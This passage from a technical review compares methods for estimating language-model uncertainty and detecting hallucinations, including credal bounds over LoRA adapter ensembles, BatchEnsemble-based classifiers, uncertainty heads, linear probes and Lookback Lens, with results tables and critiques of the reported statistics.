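The split also depends on which models are in the ensemble. *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (2023) points out that the standard formula uses the averaged prediction as a stand-in for the true model. If one member of the divided ensemble switches sides, so that three favour A and one favours B, predictive entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.82 and disagreement from 0.92 to 0.74, although the question has not changed. Mutual information has a clear interpretation if the members are a random sample from a distribution over plausible models, which is why *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*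 (2025) describes it as fundamentally Bayesian. Five adapters with hand-picked settings are not obviously such a sample. Manchingal and colleagues accept this and describe disagreement among their adapters as sensitivity to the chosen fine-tuning runs, not as a complete measure of reducible ignorance.

Even with a perfect sample, mutual information can give odd results. If the members of a very large ensemble have probabilities for option A spread evenly between 0 and 1, a common way to represent knowing nothing about the right probability, the mutual information is only 0.28 bits. It reaches its maximum of 1 bit when half the members are certain of A and the other half are certain of B. Wimmer and colleagues argue that a measure of epistemic uncertainty should be highest under complete ignorance, and mutual information fails this test. They also object to the aleatoric part, because members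 with mistaken beliefs about a question will also misjudge how ambiguous it is. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites evidence that existing estimators of epistemic uncertainty become almost useless when the data contain real ambiguity.

### Bounds instead of an average

Manchingal and colleagues avoid the split altogether by keeping the adapters' probabilities separate. For each candidate answer $a$, they record the lowest and highest probability that any adapter gives it:

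$$\underline{P}(a) = \min_m p_m(a), \qquad \overline{P}(a) = \max_m p_m(a)$$

The method is called credal after the credal set, which contains every distribution that one can form as a weighted average of the adapters. All of these averages give $a$ a probability between the two bounds, so nobody has to decide how much weight each adapter deserves. The model answers $a$ only if

$$\underline{P}(a) > \overline{P}(b) \quad \text{for every other answer } b$$

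Otherwise it returns every answer that this test has not ruled out. The divided ensemble from the earlier example would return both options, since each has a lower bound of 0.01 and an upper bound of 0.99. The undecided ensemble would also return both, because they tie at 0.5. The unanimously wrong ensemble would answer A with a lower bound of 0.99. Manchingal and colleagues acknowledge that the method misses such errors.

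The rule is very sensitive to disagreement among adapters but can miss uncertainty they share. If all four adapters gave A 55% and B 45%, the rule would answer A, even though the predictive entropy is 0.99 bits. A single adapter that disagrees with the others can prevent an answer, and for a fixed list of candidates, adding adapters can widen the bounds but not narrow them.

Applied to first tokens, the rule has the same problem with wording as mutual information. In the Diwali example it could not choose between "special", "Special", "food" and "They". For open-ended questions, Manchingal and colleagues therefore apply it to the meanings of complete answers:

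1. The adapters build up to eight partial answers in parallel. The search drops a partial answer once even the most favourable adapter gives it less probability than some complete answer gets from its least favourable adapter.
2. Each adapter judges whether pairs of complete answers give the same answer to the question. Two answers count as one meaning only if all adapters agree that they match.
3. For each adapter, the method adds up the probabilities of all answers with the same meaning.
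4. The search can't write out every possible answer, so some probability remains unexplored. The method adds each adapter's unexplored probability to its total for every meaning before taking the upper bounds, in case the missing answers belong there.

The model then answers if one meaning's lower bound exceeds every rival's upper bound and is at least as large as the unexplored probability of any adapter. In the Diwali example, the search produced five distinct answers, and all adapters judged them to have the same meaning. The adapters' total probabilities for that meaning ranged from 0.776, the lower bound, to 0.872, and at most 0.224 remained unexplored. The model therefore answered, and its answer was correct.

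Manchingal and colleagues emphasise that the rule needs no threshold, but in practice it behaves almost exactly like a threshold of 0.5 on the lower bound. If every adapter assigns a meaning more than half of its probability, less than half is left for everything else, so the rule must accept that meaning. The rule can also accept a meaning with a lower bound under 0.5, but the two rules disagreed on only nine of 2,250 test prompts.

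The search is slow. On CoQA and on TriviaQA without passages, it took 7 to 12 seconds per question, and judging the meanings took another 5 to 12 seconds. Semantic entropy with 16 samples took 2 to 3 seconds on the same hardware.

### Detecting errors on ordinary questions

To compare the credal method with other scores, Manchingal and colleagues trained five adapters on each dataset's training questions. They then measured how well each score separated wrong answers from correct ones, using 250 questions per open-ended dataset. They also tested corrupted inputs and questions from a dataset the adapters had not trained on, but the results here are for unaltered questions from the same dataset. CoQA supplies a passage, while closed-book TriviaQA asks trivia questions without one. The AUROCs for Gemma-2-9B were:

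| Score | CoQA | Closed-book TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, entropy of the first token | 0.786 | 0.729 |
| Base model, semantic entropy | 0.709 | 0.723 |
| One adapter with a Laplace posterior, Kronecker-factored | 0.812 | 0.792 |
| One adapter with a Laplace posterior, diagonal | 0.822 | 0.789 |
| Five adapters, predictive entropy | 0.806 | 0.777 |
| Five adapters, mutual information | 0.723 | 0.706 |
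| Five adapters, credal bound | 0.844 | 0.833 |

The credal score is one minus the lower bound of the best-supported meaning. The two Laplace rows approximate the loss curvature around a single adapter in different ways, and each uses 20 draws from the resulting distribution.

Mutual information, which measures disagreement alone, was a weaker detector than the same ensemble's predictive entropy on both datasets, and weaker even than the base model's entropy. This fits the worked cases, where predictive entropy is high for both the undecided and the divided ensemble, while mutual information is high only for the divided one. Disagreement over capital letters probably also adds noise.

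The differences between the better scores are harder to interpret because, with 250 questions and about a quarter of the answers wrong, each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.03 to 0.04. Comparisons are somewhat more precise than this suggests, since every score uses the same questions, but a gap of 0.01 or 0.02 still means little.

For the other two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the credal bound reached AUROCs of 0.830 and 0.740 on CoQA, and 0.833 and 0.783 on closed-book TriviaQA. Manchingal and colleagues compare it with the other scores on these models by a different measure, which is accuracy on the 80% of questions that each score rates as least uncertain:

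| Score | Llama, CoQA | Llama, TriviaQA | Qwen, CoQA | Qwen, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, entropy | 77.5% | 78.5% | 74.0% | 54.5% |
| One adapter, Kronecker-factored posterior | 74.5% | 78.5% | 77.0% | 55.5% |
| Five adapters, predictive entropy | 84.0% | 85.0% | 74.3% | 66.0% |
| Five adapters, mutual information | 81.5% | 79.5% | 79.0% | 59.5% |
| Five adapters, credal bound | 84.5% | 86.5% | 82.5% | 62.0% |

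The credal bound did best in three of the four columns, though it beat predictive entropy by only 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points in the two Llama columns. In the fourth, closed-book TriviaQA with Qwen, predictive entropy was 4 points better.

Using the rule for when to answer, Gemma answered 45.6% of closed-book TriviaQA questions and got 96% of those right, while its best-supported answers were right on 76% of all questions. About five of the 114 answers it gave were wrong, and in each case every adapter gave substantial support to the wrong meaning. On CoQA, ranking questions by the ensemble's predictive entropy and answering the same share gave about the same accuracy, so the rule's contribution there was to set the cut-off.

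The credal bound's higher AUROC on open-ended questions seems to come mostly from comparing answers by meaning. When Manchingal and colleagues applied the bound to Gemma's first tokens on closed-book TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.706, well below the 0.777 of predictive entropy. It rose to 0.833 only when they used whole answers grouped by meaning. On OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice dataset where the answer is a single letter and wording hardly matters, the credal bound and predictive entropy were nearly equal, at 0.942 and 0.944. A useful further test would score each meaning by its average probability across the five adapters instead of its minimum. If the average did as well, the bounds would add little to the ranking.

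### Is it the ensemble or the fine-tuning?

On closed-book TriviaQA with Gemma, predictive entropy has an AUROC of 0.729 for the base model and 0.777 for the ensemble. This increase may not come from ensembling alone, because the base model has no adapter, while each of the ensemble's five members has been fine-tuned on questions from the same dataset. The two AUROCs are also computed on different answers, since the base model and the ensemble each produce their own.

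Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Small Updates, Big Doubts* that fine-tuning alone can have effects of this size. They fine-tuned three models (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B) on three question-answering datasets. They supplied passages with the questions from SQuAD, but not with those from TriviaQA or NQ-Open, which contains questions people typed into a search engine. For each model and dataset, they trained a standard LoRA adapter and two variants, DoRA and PiSSA, on 2,500 questions for one epoch. They never combined the adapters into an ensemble. They compared seven hallucination detectors before and after fine-tuning, using GPT-5-mini to judge whether the answers to about 2,000 test questions were correct.

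Accuracy rose by 2.6 to 6.1 percentage points on TriviaQA, 0.4 to 3.1 on NQ-Open and 0.1 to 1.6 on SQuAD. Several detectors improved by more than this might suggest. The table shows AUROCs on TriviaQA for the base model and for the same model with one LoRA adapter:

| Detector | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82 → 0.87 | 0.83 → 0.87 | 0.79 → 0.88 |
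| Probability of the whole answer | 0.82 → 0.87 | 0.81 → 0.90 | 0.76 → 0.87 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.85 → 0.83 | 0.83 → 0.81 | 0.74 → 0.78 |

Mean token entropy was less consistent than the other two. Averaged over the three types of adapter, it got better in five of the nine combinations of model and dataset. The four where it got worse were all from the two 3B models on questions without passages.

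One of their examples shows how an error can become easier to detect without the model learning anything new. Asked when income inequality began to increase in the US, the base Llama model answered "After the 1970s". The graders applied a strict standard and marked this wrong because the reference answer was "1970s". A detector that compares sampled answers gave it an uncertainty score of 0.02, but gave a score of 0.67 to essentially the same answer from the PiSSA version.

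Hu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning makes models less overconfident when they are wrong. For Llama on NQ-Open, they measured the share of wrong answers with below-median uncertainty, scored by the probability of the whole answer. That share was 34.7% for the base model and fell by up to 5 percentage points after fine-tuning. They suspect that token entropy benefits less because it also reflects vocabulary and sentence structure. Fine-tuning may also teach the model a uniform style of short answer. The probability of a whole answer would then depend less on phrasing and more on content, which would help explain why that score improved so much.

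Their claim that fine-tuning consistently makes hallucinations easier to detect is somewhat too strong. With a LoRA adapter on Llama, the AUROC of the sample-comparison detector on TriviaQA rose from 0.874 to 0.889, but its PR-AUC fell from 0.794 to 0.746. Part of that drop may be due to the smaller share of wrong answers after fine-tuning. Linear probes, simple classifiers that predict errors from a model's internal activations, improved on TriviaQA but got worse on NQ-Open.

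These results don't prove that fine-tuning caused the ensemble's gain on Gemma. Hu and colleagues did not test Gemma, and mean token entropy, the detector most similar to the one in that comparison, often declined. The Laplace rows are better evidence because they also use a fine-tuned adapter. On Gemma, one adapter with a Laplace posterior matched or slightly exceeded the predictive entropy of five adapters on both open-ended datasets. This suggests that the gain may not require separately trained adapters.

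With Llama, by contrast, one adapter with a Laplace posterior was no more accurate than the base model on the least uncertain 80% of questions, while the ensemble was 6.5 percentage points more accurate than the base model on both datasets. But accuracy on these questions also rises when a model answers more questions correctly overall, so the ensemble might not have been better at spotting its own errors. The single adapter was also one of the two smallest of the five, with rank 4.

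The missing control is each of the five adapters on its own, without a Laplace posterior. Researchers could fix one answer to each question, label it once, and compute the first-token entropy of the base model, of each adapter and of the five-adapter average. The difference between the base model and a typical single adapter would measure the effect of fine-tuning, and any further improvement from averaging would be the effect of the ensemble. Manchingal and colleagues also did not test whether varying the ranks and learning rates helps. Repeating the test with adapters that differ only in random seed would show whether it does.

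## Classifying hallucinations from ensemble uncertainty

The comparisons above rank answers by one uncertainty score at a time. Arteaga and colleagues instead fed several scores from the same ensemble to a trained classifier, and tested it separately on faithfulness and factual hallucinations. The work grew out of Arteaga's master's thesis at Uppsala University, and they published it at the Northern Lights Deep Learning Conference in January 2025. In their main results, BatchEnsemble reached 97.8% accuracy on faithfulness hallucinations and 68.0% on factual ones. These two figures are hard to compare because the tests use very different questions and labels.

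All the ensembles started from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Arteaga and colleagues note on their conference poster that they could train four BatchEnsemble members on a single A40 GPU. The ensemble was about as accurate on its tasks as an ordinary fine-tuned model. The method is therefore practical to train, and the remaining question is how much its uncertainty estimates help.

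### Four numbers per answer

For each token of an answer, the ensemble provides a predictive entropy and an aleatoric uncertainty. Arteaga and colleagues reduced these to four features:

1. the predictive entropy of the first token
2. the aleatoric uncertainty of the first token
3. the average predictive entropy over all tokens of the answer
4. the average aleatoric uncertainty over all tokens of the answer

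A classifier that uses both quantities can separate cases that predictive entropy alone cannot, such as the undecided and divided ensembles in the earlier example.

Epistemic uncertainty is missing from the list. Arteaga and colleagues tried it as an additional feature and found that it lowered accuracy, probably, they suggest, because the features are correlated. They don't report the size of the drop or which classifiers it affected. In any case, the result doesn't show that disagreement among members is useless, because the four features already contain it. Let $H$ be the predictive entropy of the first token and $A$ its aleatoric uncertainty, so that the epistemic uncertainty is $H - A$. A classifier that adds up weighted features then satisfies

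$$w_1 H + w_2 A + w_3 (H - A) = (w_1 + w_3)\,H + (w_2 - w_3)\,A$$

so it can achieve the same effect by changing the first two weights. Other types of classifier may behave a little differently when they get the difference as a separate number, but it gives them no new information.

The four features also reduce to two when the answer is a single token, as when the model answers a multiple-choice question with only a letter, because the average over one token is that token's value.

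Arteaga and colleagues trained five standard classifiers on these features. Logistic regression adds up the weighted features, so it separates the two classes with a straight boundary, while a support vector machine can use a curved one. A decision tree splits the data on one feature at a time, and a random forest averages many such trees. K-nearest neighbours gives each answer the most common label among the training answers with the most similar features. All five used the default settings of scikit-learn, a widely used software library. Each classifier learned from 80% of the labelled outputs. For each method of estimating uncertainty, the main result is the accuracy of the classifier that did best on the remaining outputs.

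The methods were BatchEnsemble with and without injected noise, a LoRA ensemble, and repeated sampling from one fine-tuned model. The sampling baseline chose among the five most likely tokens at a temperature of 0.5, which squares the token probabilities and rescales them (a 60/40 split becomes about 69/31). Because the model and prompt are the same each time, every sample draws its first token from the same distribution. The first-token score is therefore the entropy of one model and does not measure disagreement between ensemble members.

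### The faithfulness test

Arteaga and colleagues first fine-tuned their models only on questions that the passage answers. The models then answered every unanswerable question in the test, so all the outputs were hallucinations and a classifier had no other outputs to distinguish them from. They kept this set-up for a separate test of distribution shift, but for the faithfulness test they made a new dataset of 28,000 answerable and 14,000 unanswerable questions from SQuAD 2.0, with "I don't know" as the correct response to the unanswerable ones. They trained on 40,000 of these questions and kept 2,000 for validation. They prompted the model to answer only from the passage, and to reply "I don't know" if the answer was missing or the model was unsure.

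The two answers whose token entropies appeared earlier come from prompts of this kind. In one, the question is what identifies microbes, and the answer, pattern recognition receptors, is in a passage about the immune system. The model copied the phrase, with an entropy of 0.18 bits at the first token and at most 0.01 after that. In the other, a passage lists a city's parks, including Park Skaryszewski, which is by the right bank of the river Vistula. The question is which park is close to "Vistula street", which isn't in the passage. The expected answer was "I don't know", according to Arteaga's lecture slides, *Hallucination in LLMs*. The model named Park Skaryszewski, with 2.02 bits at the first token. Arteaga and colleagues think it confused the river bank with the street.

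The 2.02 bits seem to reflect little doubt about which park to name. The answer's first three tokens were "P", "ark" and "Sk". Several parks in the passage have names beginning with "Park", so the model had to choose between them at the third token, where the entropy was only 0.56 bits, about what an 87-to-13 split would give. At the first token, the choice was between naming a park and other ways to begin, presumably including the "I" of "I don't know". First-token entropy may therefore mostly measure how close the model came to abstaining.

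Arteaga and colleagues connect the sharp drop in entropy after the first token to "snowballing", a model's tendency to continue an error once it has started one. But entropy also fell to almost nothing after the first token of the correct answer, so the drop alone doesn't indicate a hallucination.

All four methods did well with at least one classifier. The table shows accuracy in percent for every combination:

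| Classifier | BatchEnsemble | BatchEnsemble with noise | LoRA ensemble | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 89.7 | 85.0 | 89.9 | 82.2 |
| Decision tree | 96.8 | 95.8 | 89.2 | 91.9 |
| Support vector machine | 92.7 | 91.0 | 90.4 | 87.2 |
| Random forest | **97.8** | **96.5** | **92.5** | **92.1** |
| Nearest neighbours | 95.9 | **96.5** | 92.1 | 90.3 |

The choice of classifier changes the BatchEnsemble result by 8.1 percentage points, more than the 5.7-point gap between BatchEnsemble and sampling in the headline figures. With logistic regression, the LoRA ensemble and BatchEnsemble are nearly tied.

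The larger problem is that the labels depend only on whether the model replied "I don't know". Every test question was unanswerable, so any other reply counted as a hallucination. Searching the output for that phrase would recover essentially all of the labels without any uncertainty estimate, so the 97.8% measures how well four entropy values can predict something already visible in the text.

That program would not be enough in ordinary use, because nobody knows in advance which questions the passage answers. A detector would have to distinguish unsupported answers, such as the park, from supported ones, such as the receptors. The contrast between 2.02 and 0.18 bits illustrates this distinction, but the test contained no supported answers, so the classifiers neither learned it nor were tested on it. They learned to distinguish the park from "I don't know", and these results don't show how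 they would classify the receptors.

Replacing logistic regression with a random forest raised accuracy by 8.1 points for BatchEnsemble and 9.9 for sampling. This suggests that hallucinations don't simply have higher entropy, because a linear boundary should then work nearly as well as a more complicated one. One possible reason for the gain is that "I don't know" is always the same string. Suppose it takes up five tokens and only the first is uncertain. Its average entropy is then always one fifth of its first-token entropy. For answers of two and seven tokens where only the first is uncertain, the ratios would be one half and one seventh. A linear boundary can't isolate a ratio that lies between those of shorter and longer answers, but a random forest can come close. In that case, part of the accuracy would come from recognising the length of a stock phrase. This is only a conjecture, and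 it fits the LoRA ensemble less well, since the random forest gained just 2.6 points there. Repeating the test with only the two first-token features would show whether average entropy plays this role.

Arteaga and colleagues argue that the high accuracy supports the view that a model's internal states reflect whether its output is hallucinated, and they compare their finding with earlier work by Azaria and Mitchell. Their test is weak evidence for this view because the features come from output probabilities, and a difference between abstaining and answering is enough to explain the result.

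The paper also doesn't report how often each model hallucinated, so it is unclear how much better 97.8% is than a constant guess. Logistic regression rarely does much worse than always predicting the more common class, so based on its accuracy, that class probably made up no more than about 90% of the BatchEnsemble outputs and 82% of the sampling outputs. Within those limits, the ranking of the methods could still reverse. If that class made up 89% of the BatchEnsemble outputs and 75% of the sampling outputs, the best classifiers would have improved on a constant guess by about 9 and 17 points respectively.

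Chance in the choice of test questions is a smaller concern here. On 1,000 test outputs, BatchEnsemble's best classifier made 22 mistakes and the sampling baseline's best made 79, a gap far too large to be random. The entropies clearly differ between outputs where the model abstained and outputs where it answered, and classifiers separated the two more accurately with BatchEnsemble's entropies than with those from sampling.

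Small changes would make the test more informative. Arteaga and colleagues already used 5,000 answerable questions to measure how well their models answer. They could mix these with the unanswerable ones, set aside every "I don't know", and check whether uncertainty separates the remaining answers into supported and unsupported, which a search for that phrase could not do.

### The factual test

For factual hallucinations, Arteaga and colleagues used MMLU because the developers of Mistral 7B had used it as a benchmark without training on it. They fine-tuned each model on 40,000 questions from the dataset's training material, again with 2,000 for validation, and collected answers to 5,000 test questions. Each model had to pick one of the options, and the researchers labelled every wrong choice a factual hallucination.

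Unlike the faithfulness label, the factual label can't be determined from the output alone, because a wrong letter looks just like a right one. A classifier can therefore succeed only if the uncertainty scores carry information about correctness. This makes the 68.0% result for factual hallucinations more meaningful than the much higher result for faithfulness.

The label is still fairly broad. A wrong choice can come from a factual error, a mistake in reasoning or calculation, or an answer in the wrong format. Before fine-tuning, the Mistral model scored 0.0% on these questions, while random guessing among four options would give about 25%, so its answers were most likely not in the expected form. Fine-tuning mostly fixed this for the single model, which reached 56.3%, but the paper doesn't report how many of the remaining errors were format failures.

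The choice of classifier matters here too, though the pattern is different:

| Classifier | BatchEnsemble | BatchEnsemble with noise | LoRA ensemble | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | **68.0** | 66.3 | 71.1 | **69.6** |
| Decision tree | 63.6 | 59.0 | 70.8 | 61.3 |
| Support vector machine | 67.3 | **66.9** | 72.3 | **69.6** |
| Random forest | 63.9 | 60.1 | **73.9** | 61.3 |
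| Nearest neighbours | 64.1 | 61.6 | 72.9 | 65.3 |

The random forest was the best classifier for every method in the faithfulness test (once in a tie), but here it is among the worst for three of the four. By default, a decision tree keeps splitting until it fits its training examples almost perfectly. If right and wrong answers have overlapping entropies, many of those splits fit noise, and averaging the trees only partly corrects for it.

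The ranking of the three methods also depends on the classifier. The LoRA ensemble ranks first with both, but its lead over sampling grows from 1.5 points with logistic regression to 12.5 points with a random forest. BatchEnsemble ranks last with logistic regression and second with a random forest.

Picking the best of five classifiers on the test data makes every headline figure somewhat too high. If the five were equally good and their results varied independently by about 1.7 points, the best would on average appear 2 points better than it is. The inflation is probably smaller, since all five classify the same answers and their scores tend to be too high or too low together. Choosing the classifier on separate validation data would have avoided the problem.

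### How large are the factual differences?

The published accuracies can be used to infer the size of the factual test set. A fifth of 5,000 outputs is 1,000, and any accuracy measured on 1,000 outputs is a multiple of 0.1%. The faithfulness accuracies fit that size, but several factual ones, such as 71.07% and 73.87%, do not. All fifteen factual accuracies for BatchEnsemble, the LoRA ensemble and sampling fit a test set of 750 answers, where 73.87% means 554 correct classifications. The five for BatchEnsemble with noise fit 656. These sizes are inferred from the percentages, and Arteaga and colleagues neither state them nor explain why these sets would be smaller. They link to the project's code, and a rerun that counts the labels could settle both the sizes and the missing hallucination rates.

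With 750 answers, the standard error of BatchEnsemble's accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.68 \times 0.32}{750}} \approx 0.017$$

or 1.7 percentage points. The standard error of a difference between two methods is about 2.3 to 2.4 points if one treats their results as independent. Sampling's lead of 1.6 points over BatchEnsemble is therefore well within the noise, and Arteaga and colleagues themselves say it may be due to randomness. The LoRA ensemble's lead of 5.9 points over BatchEnsemble is about 2.5 standard errors, so it probably isn't chance alone. Its lead of 4.3 points over sampling, at 1.8 standard errors, is less certain.

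With a test set of 1,000 questions, the standard error would fall only to 1.5 points, and the conclusions would be the same. This calculation accounts only for chance in which questions were sampled. Results could also vary between training runs, but the paper doesn't report repeated runs. If all methods used logistic regression, the LoRA ensemble's lead over BatchEnsemble would shrink to 3.1 points, or 1.3 standard errors.

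The comparison with a constant guess is much clearer. Each method's task accuracy on the 5,000 questions shows roughly how often its model was wrong, and so how well a detector would do by always giving the same verdict:

| Method | Wrong answers | Best constant guess | Best classifier | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchEnsemble | 43.3% | 56.7% | 68.0% | 11.3 |
| BatchEnsemble with noise | 46.8% | 53.2% | 66.9% | 13.7 |
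| LoRA ensemble | 55.4% | 55.4% | 73.9% | 18.5 |
| Sampling (single model) | 43.7% | 56.3% | 69.6% | 13.3 |

The gains are approximate because the share of errors in the smaller test sets may differ a little, but even the smallest gain is more than six standard errors. Entropy therefore carries information about whether a multiple-choice answer is wrong, though the sampling result shows that one model's entropy may be enough to provide it. These results give no sign that BatchEnsemble's four members detect factual errors better than a single model, which agrees with the earlier finding that several adapters often add little to one well-chosen adapter.

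### Each method grades its own mistakes

The LoRA ensemble's uncertainty scores seem to be the most useful for detecting factual errors. But each classifier had to detect its own model's errors, and the LoRA ensemble made about 600 more than BatchEnsemble in 5,000 questions. Some of these additional errors may have been easy to detect.

Format failures are one possible explanation. Strong weight decay kept the LoRA ensemble close to the original model, which scored 0.0% on MMLU, so the ensemble may sometimes have responded in the original model's style. Such a response would count as a factual hallucination, and its entropies might be quite different from those of a single-letter answer. This would also help explain why decision trees and random forests did so well for the LoRA ensemble and so badly for the others. Reading a sample of the LoRA ensemble's wrong answers would help decide between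 this explanation and Arteaga and colleagues' explanation that the decay made the members more random.

For a user, what matters is how many good answers get through. Accuracy alone doesn't determine this, since it doesn't distinguish missed errors from false alarms, and the paper reports neither precision nor recall. As an illustration, suppose each method answers 1,000 questions and its best classifier makes equal numbers of both kinds of mistake:

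| Method | Answers without a flag | Of these, correct |
|---|---|---|
| BatchEnsemble | 567 | 407 (72%) |
| LoRA ensemble | 446 | 315 (71%) |
| Sampling (single model) | 563 | 411 (73%) |

Under this assumption, the answers that pass are about equally reliable for all three methods, but the LoRA ensemble passes about 120 fewer. Its better detector only makes up for its worse model, so there would be little reason to prefer it, at least in the form tested here.

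The same 68% accuracy could come from a different split between missed errors and false alarms. In the case above, BatchEnsemble's classifier catches 273 of the model's 433 errors and raises 160 false alarms. It could instead catch 173 errors and raise 60 false alarms. The first split might suit a system where a person checks every flag, and the second might suit one where each check is expensive.

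Comparing the uncertainty scores themselves would require every method to score the same answers. Researchers could take one model's responses to the 5,000 questions, label them once, and have each ensemble compute its entropies for those responses. If a LoRA ensemble still performed best, it would have better uncertainty estimates and not just errors that are easier to detect.

### Does each type of error have its own uncertainty?

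Arteaga and colleagues also hypothesized, more ambitiously, that aleatoric uncertainty might correspond to faithfulness hallucinations and epistemic uncertainty to factual ones. The idea has some appeal because a passage without the answer leaves several responses open, as an ambiguous question does. A wrong answer in an exam, meanwhile, often results from missing knowledge, which more training could supply.

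Arteaga and colleagues could not confirm it, and they conclude that current methods of measuring epistemic uncertainty lack the necessary diversity. Their poster lists the question as future work. The published accuracies can't settle it either, because every classifier used predictive entropy and aleatoric uncertainty together. A direct test would train one classifier on aleatoric uncertainty alone and another on epistemic uncertainty alone, then compare their accuracy on both tasks.

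With injected noise, which was meant to increase diversity, accuracy was 1.3 points lower on the faithfulness test and 1.1 points lower on the factual error test. Both differences are small enough to be chance. The paper doesn't report how much the BatchEnsemble members disagreed in either version. If they hardly disagreed, predictive entropy and aleatoric uncertainty would be nearly equal. For a one-letter answer, all four features would then be close to each other and to the value a single model provides.

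## Uncertainty heads and adapters trained to detect errors

The classifiers of Arteaga and colleagues used only four numbers per answer, all computed from output probabilities. A language model computes many more internal signals as it generates each token, and researchers can train a detector on those instead. Such a detector doesn't need an ensemble or repeated sampling, but it does need a large set of labelled errors.

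In *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) trained an uncertainty head that scores each claim in a long answer separately.

### How the uncertainty head works

The most important inputs are attention weights. Each layer of a language model contains several attention heads (a different thing from the uncertainty head), which compute how much information the current token takes from each earlier one. Scoring a claim takes five steps:

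1. For every token of the answer, the method collects the attention weights to the few tokens just before it. Looking back two to five tokens worked best, and the final version for Mistral 7B looks back two. That model has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, so this gives up to 2,048 weights per token.
2. It adds the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens at that position.
3. A small network compresses these numbers into a shorter vector and adds a learned marker for whether the token belongs to the claim.
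4. A small transformer, the same type of network as the language model itself, combines the vectors of different tokens. The version for Mistral has two layers.
5. The method averages the transformer's outputs over the tokens of the claim, and a two-layer classifier turns the average into a score between 0 and 1.

If $z_t$ is the transformer's output for token $t$ and $g$ is the classifier, the score of claim $c$ is

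$$U(c) = g\Big(\frac{1}{|c|}\sum_{t \in c} z_t\Big)$$

Training changes only the head, so the language model gives exactly the same answers with or without it.

Two preceding tokens are enough. Shelmanov and colleagues think this is because the small transformer can combine information from the whole answer, which makes up for the short window. They also found that most attention heads have almost no correlation with errors, while a few have a moderate one, and that the correlation is strongest for the attention weight on the immediately preceding token.

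The head has about 10 million parameters, takes up 40 MB and adds 4.9% to the time Mistral needs to generate an answer. The 4.9% excludes the step that splits the answer into claims. GPT-4o did this in the experiments, but Shelmanov and colleagues expect that a small specialised model could do it with negligible overhead.

When an answer contains reasoning, a score averaged over tokens doesn't separate a doubtful conclusion from a doubtful step towards it. *ChainUQ* (2026) criticizes existing heads for this. Its detector first scores the conclusion, then adjusts that score based on how consistent the reasoning is.

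### Labels from another model

To train the head, Shelmanov and colleagues asked Mistral for 3,300 biographies of fairly famous people. GPT-4o split them into 57,671 claims and labelled each one supported, unsupported or unknown. It used "unknown" for statements too general to check. The prompts contained no passage, so "supported" here means true, and the head learns to detect factual hallucinations. Labelling cost about $100. The researchers did not use artificial errors because these could differ from the model's own.

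*Gaokerena* (2026) applies the same framework to a Persian medical model and describes token-level labels. Tokens in hallucinated claims get a 1, and tokens in supported claims get a 0. Training ignores tokens outside any claim, such as punctuation and headings.

GPT-4o makes mistakes too. The paper describes no search or reference text for the labelling step, so the labels apparently depend on what GPT-4o itself has learned. If its mistakes are random, they do limited harm. Let $q$ be the probability that a claim with certain internal signals is false. Suppose GPT-4o rejects a share $a$ of true claims and accepts a share $b$ of false ones, whatever the signals. The probability that the claim gets the label "unsupported" is then

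$$a + (1 - a - b)\,q$$

With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.2$, this ranges from 0.1 for a claim that is certainly true to 0.8 for one that is certainly false. The order of the claims stays the same, so a head with enough training data could still rank them correctly. Its scores would be inaccurate, though, and a test with equally noisy labels would understate its performance.

Systematic mistakes are a bigger problem. If Mistral and GPT-4o both reproduce a popular myth, GPT-4o labels it "supported" and the head learns to give it a low score. GPT-4o also labelled the test claims, so that low score would count as correct in the test. This set-up may also favour trained detectors over untrained ones such as entropy scores, because only trained detectors can learn GPT-4o's labelling habits, including any tendency to reject obscure but true details.

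### Probes and Lookback Lens

A linear probe is much simpler than the uncertainty head. Its input is the hidden state $h_t$, the vector that one layer of the model produces for token $t$, and its score is

$$p_t = \sigma(w^{\top} h_t + b)$$

where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the hidden state has 4,096 entries, the probe has 4,097 trainable parameters. SAPLMA, by Azaria and Mitchell, uses a small multi-layer network on hidden states instead of a single weighted sum. Factoscope, another trained detector, adds further signals, such as how the rank of the chosen token changes from layer to layer.

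Chuang and colleagues designed Lookback Lens for faithfulness errors. Their idea was that a model is more likely to depart from the supplied text when its attention goes mostly to what it has already written. For each attention head, the method computes

$$\text{lookback ratio} = \frac{A_{\text{prompt}}}{A_{\text{prompt}} + A_{\text{output}}}$$

where $A_{\text{prompt}}$ is the average attention weight per token of the prompt and $A_{\text{output}}$ is the average per token generated so far. Suppose the prompt has 100 tokens, the model has generated 20, and its attention splits evenly between the two. The averages are 0.005 and 0.025, so the ratio is 0.17. A logistic regression then combines the ratios of all attention heads, of which Mistral 7B has 1,024.

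The ratio measures where the information comes from but not whether the model uses it correctly. A model may attend closely to the Eiffel Tower passage and still misread its dates, giving 1887 as the year of completion. The uncertainty head's attention weights cover a window of only two tokens, so they almost never reach back to a supplied passage and contain no direct sign of whether the model used it.

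### Results on biographies

Shelmanov and colleagues compared these detectors on 100 new biographies from each of two models. The trained detectors had all learned from biographies. The table shows the PR-AUC for finding false claims. Claim-conditioned probability, the best untrained score, uses a separate entailment model to discount uncertainty that doesn't affect the claim's meaning.

| Detector | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
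|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Lookback Lens | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Factoscope | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Uncertainty head | 0.66 | 0.46 |

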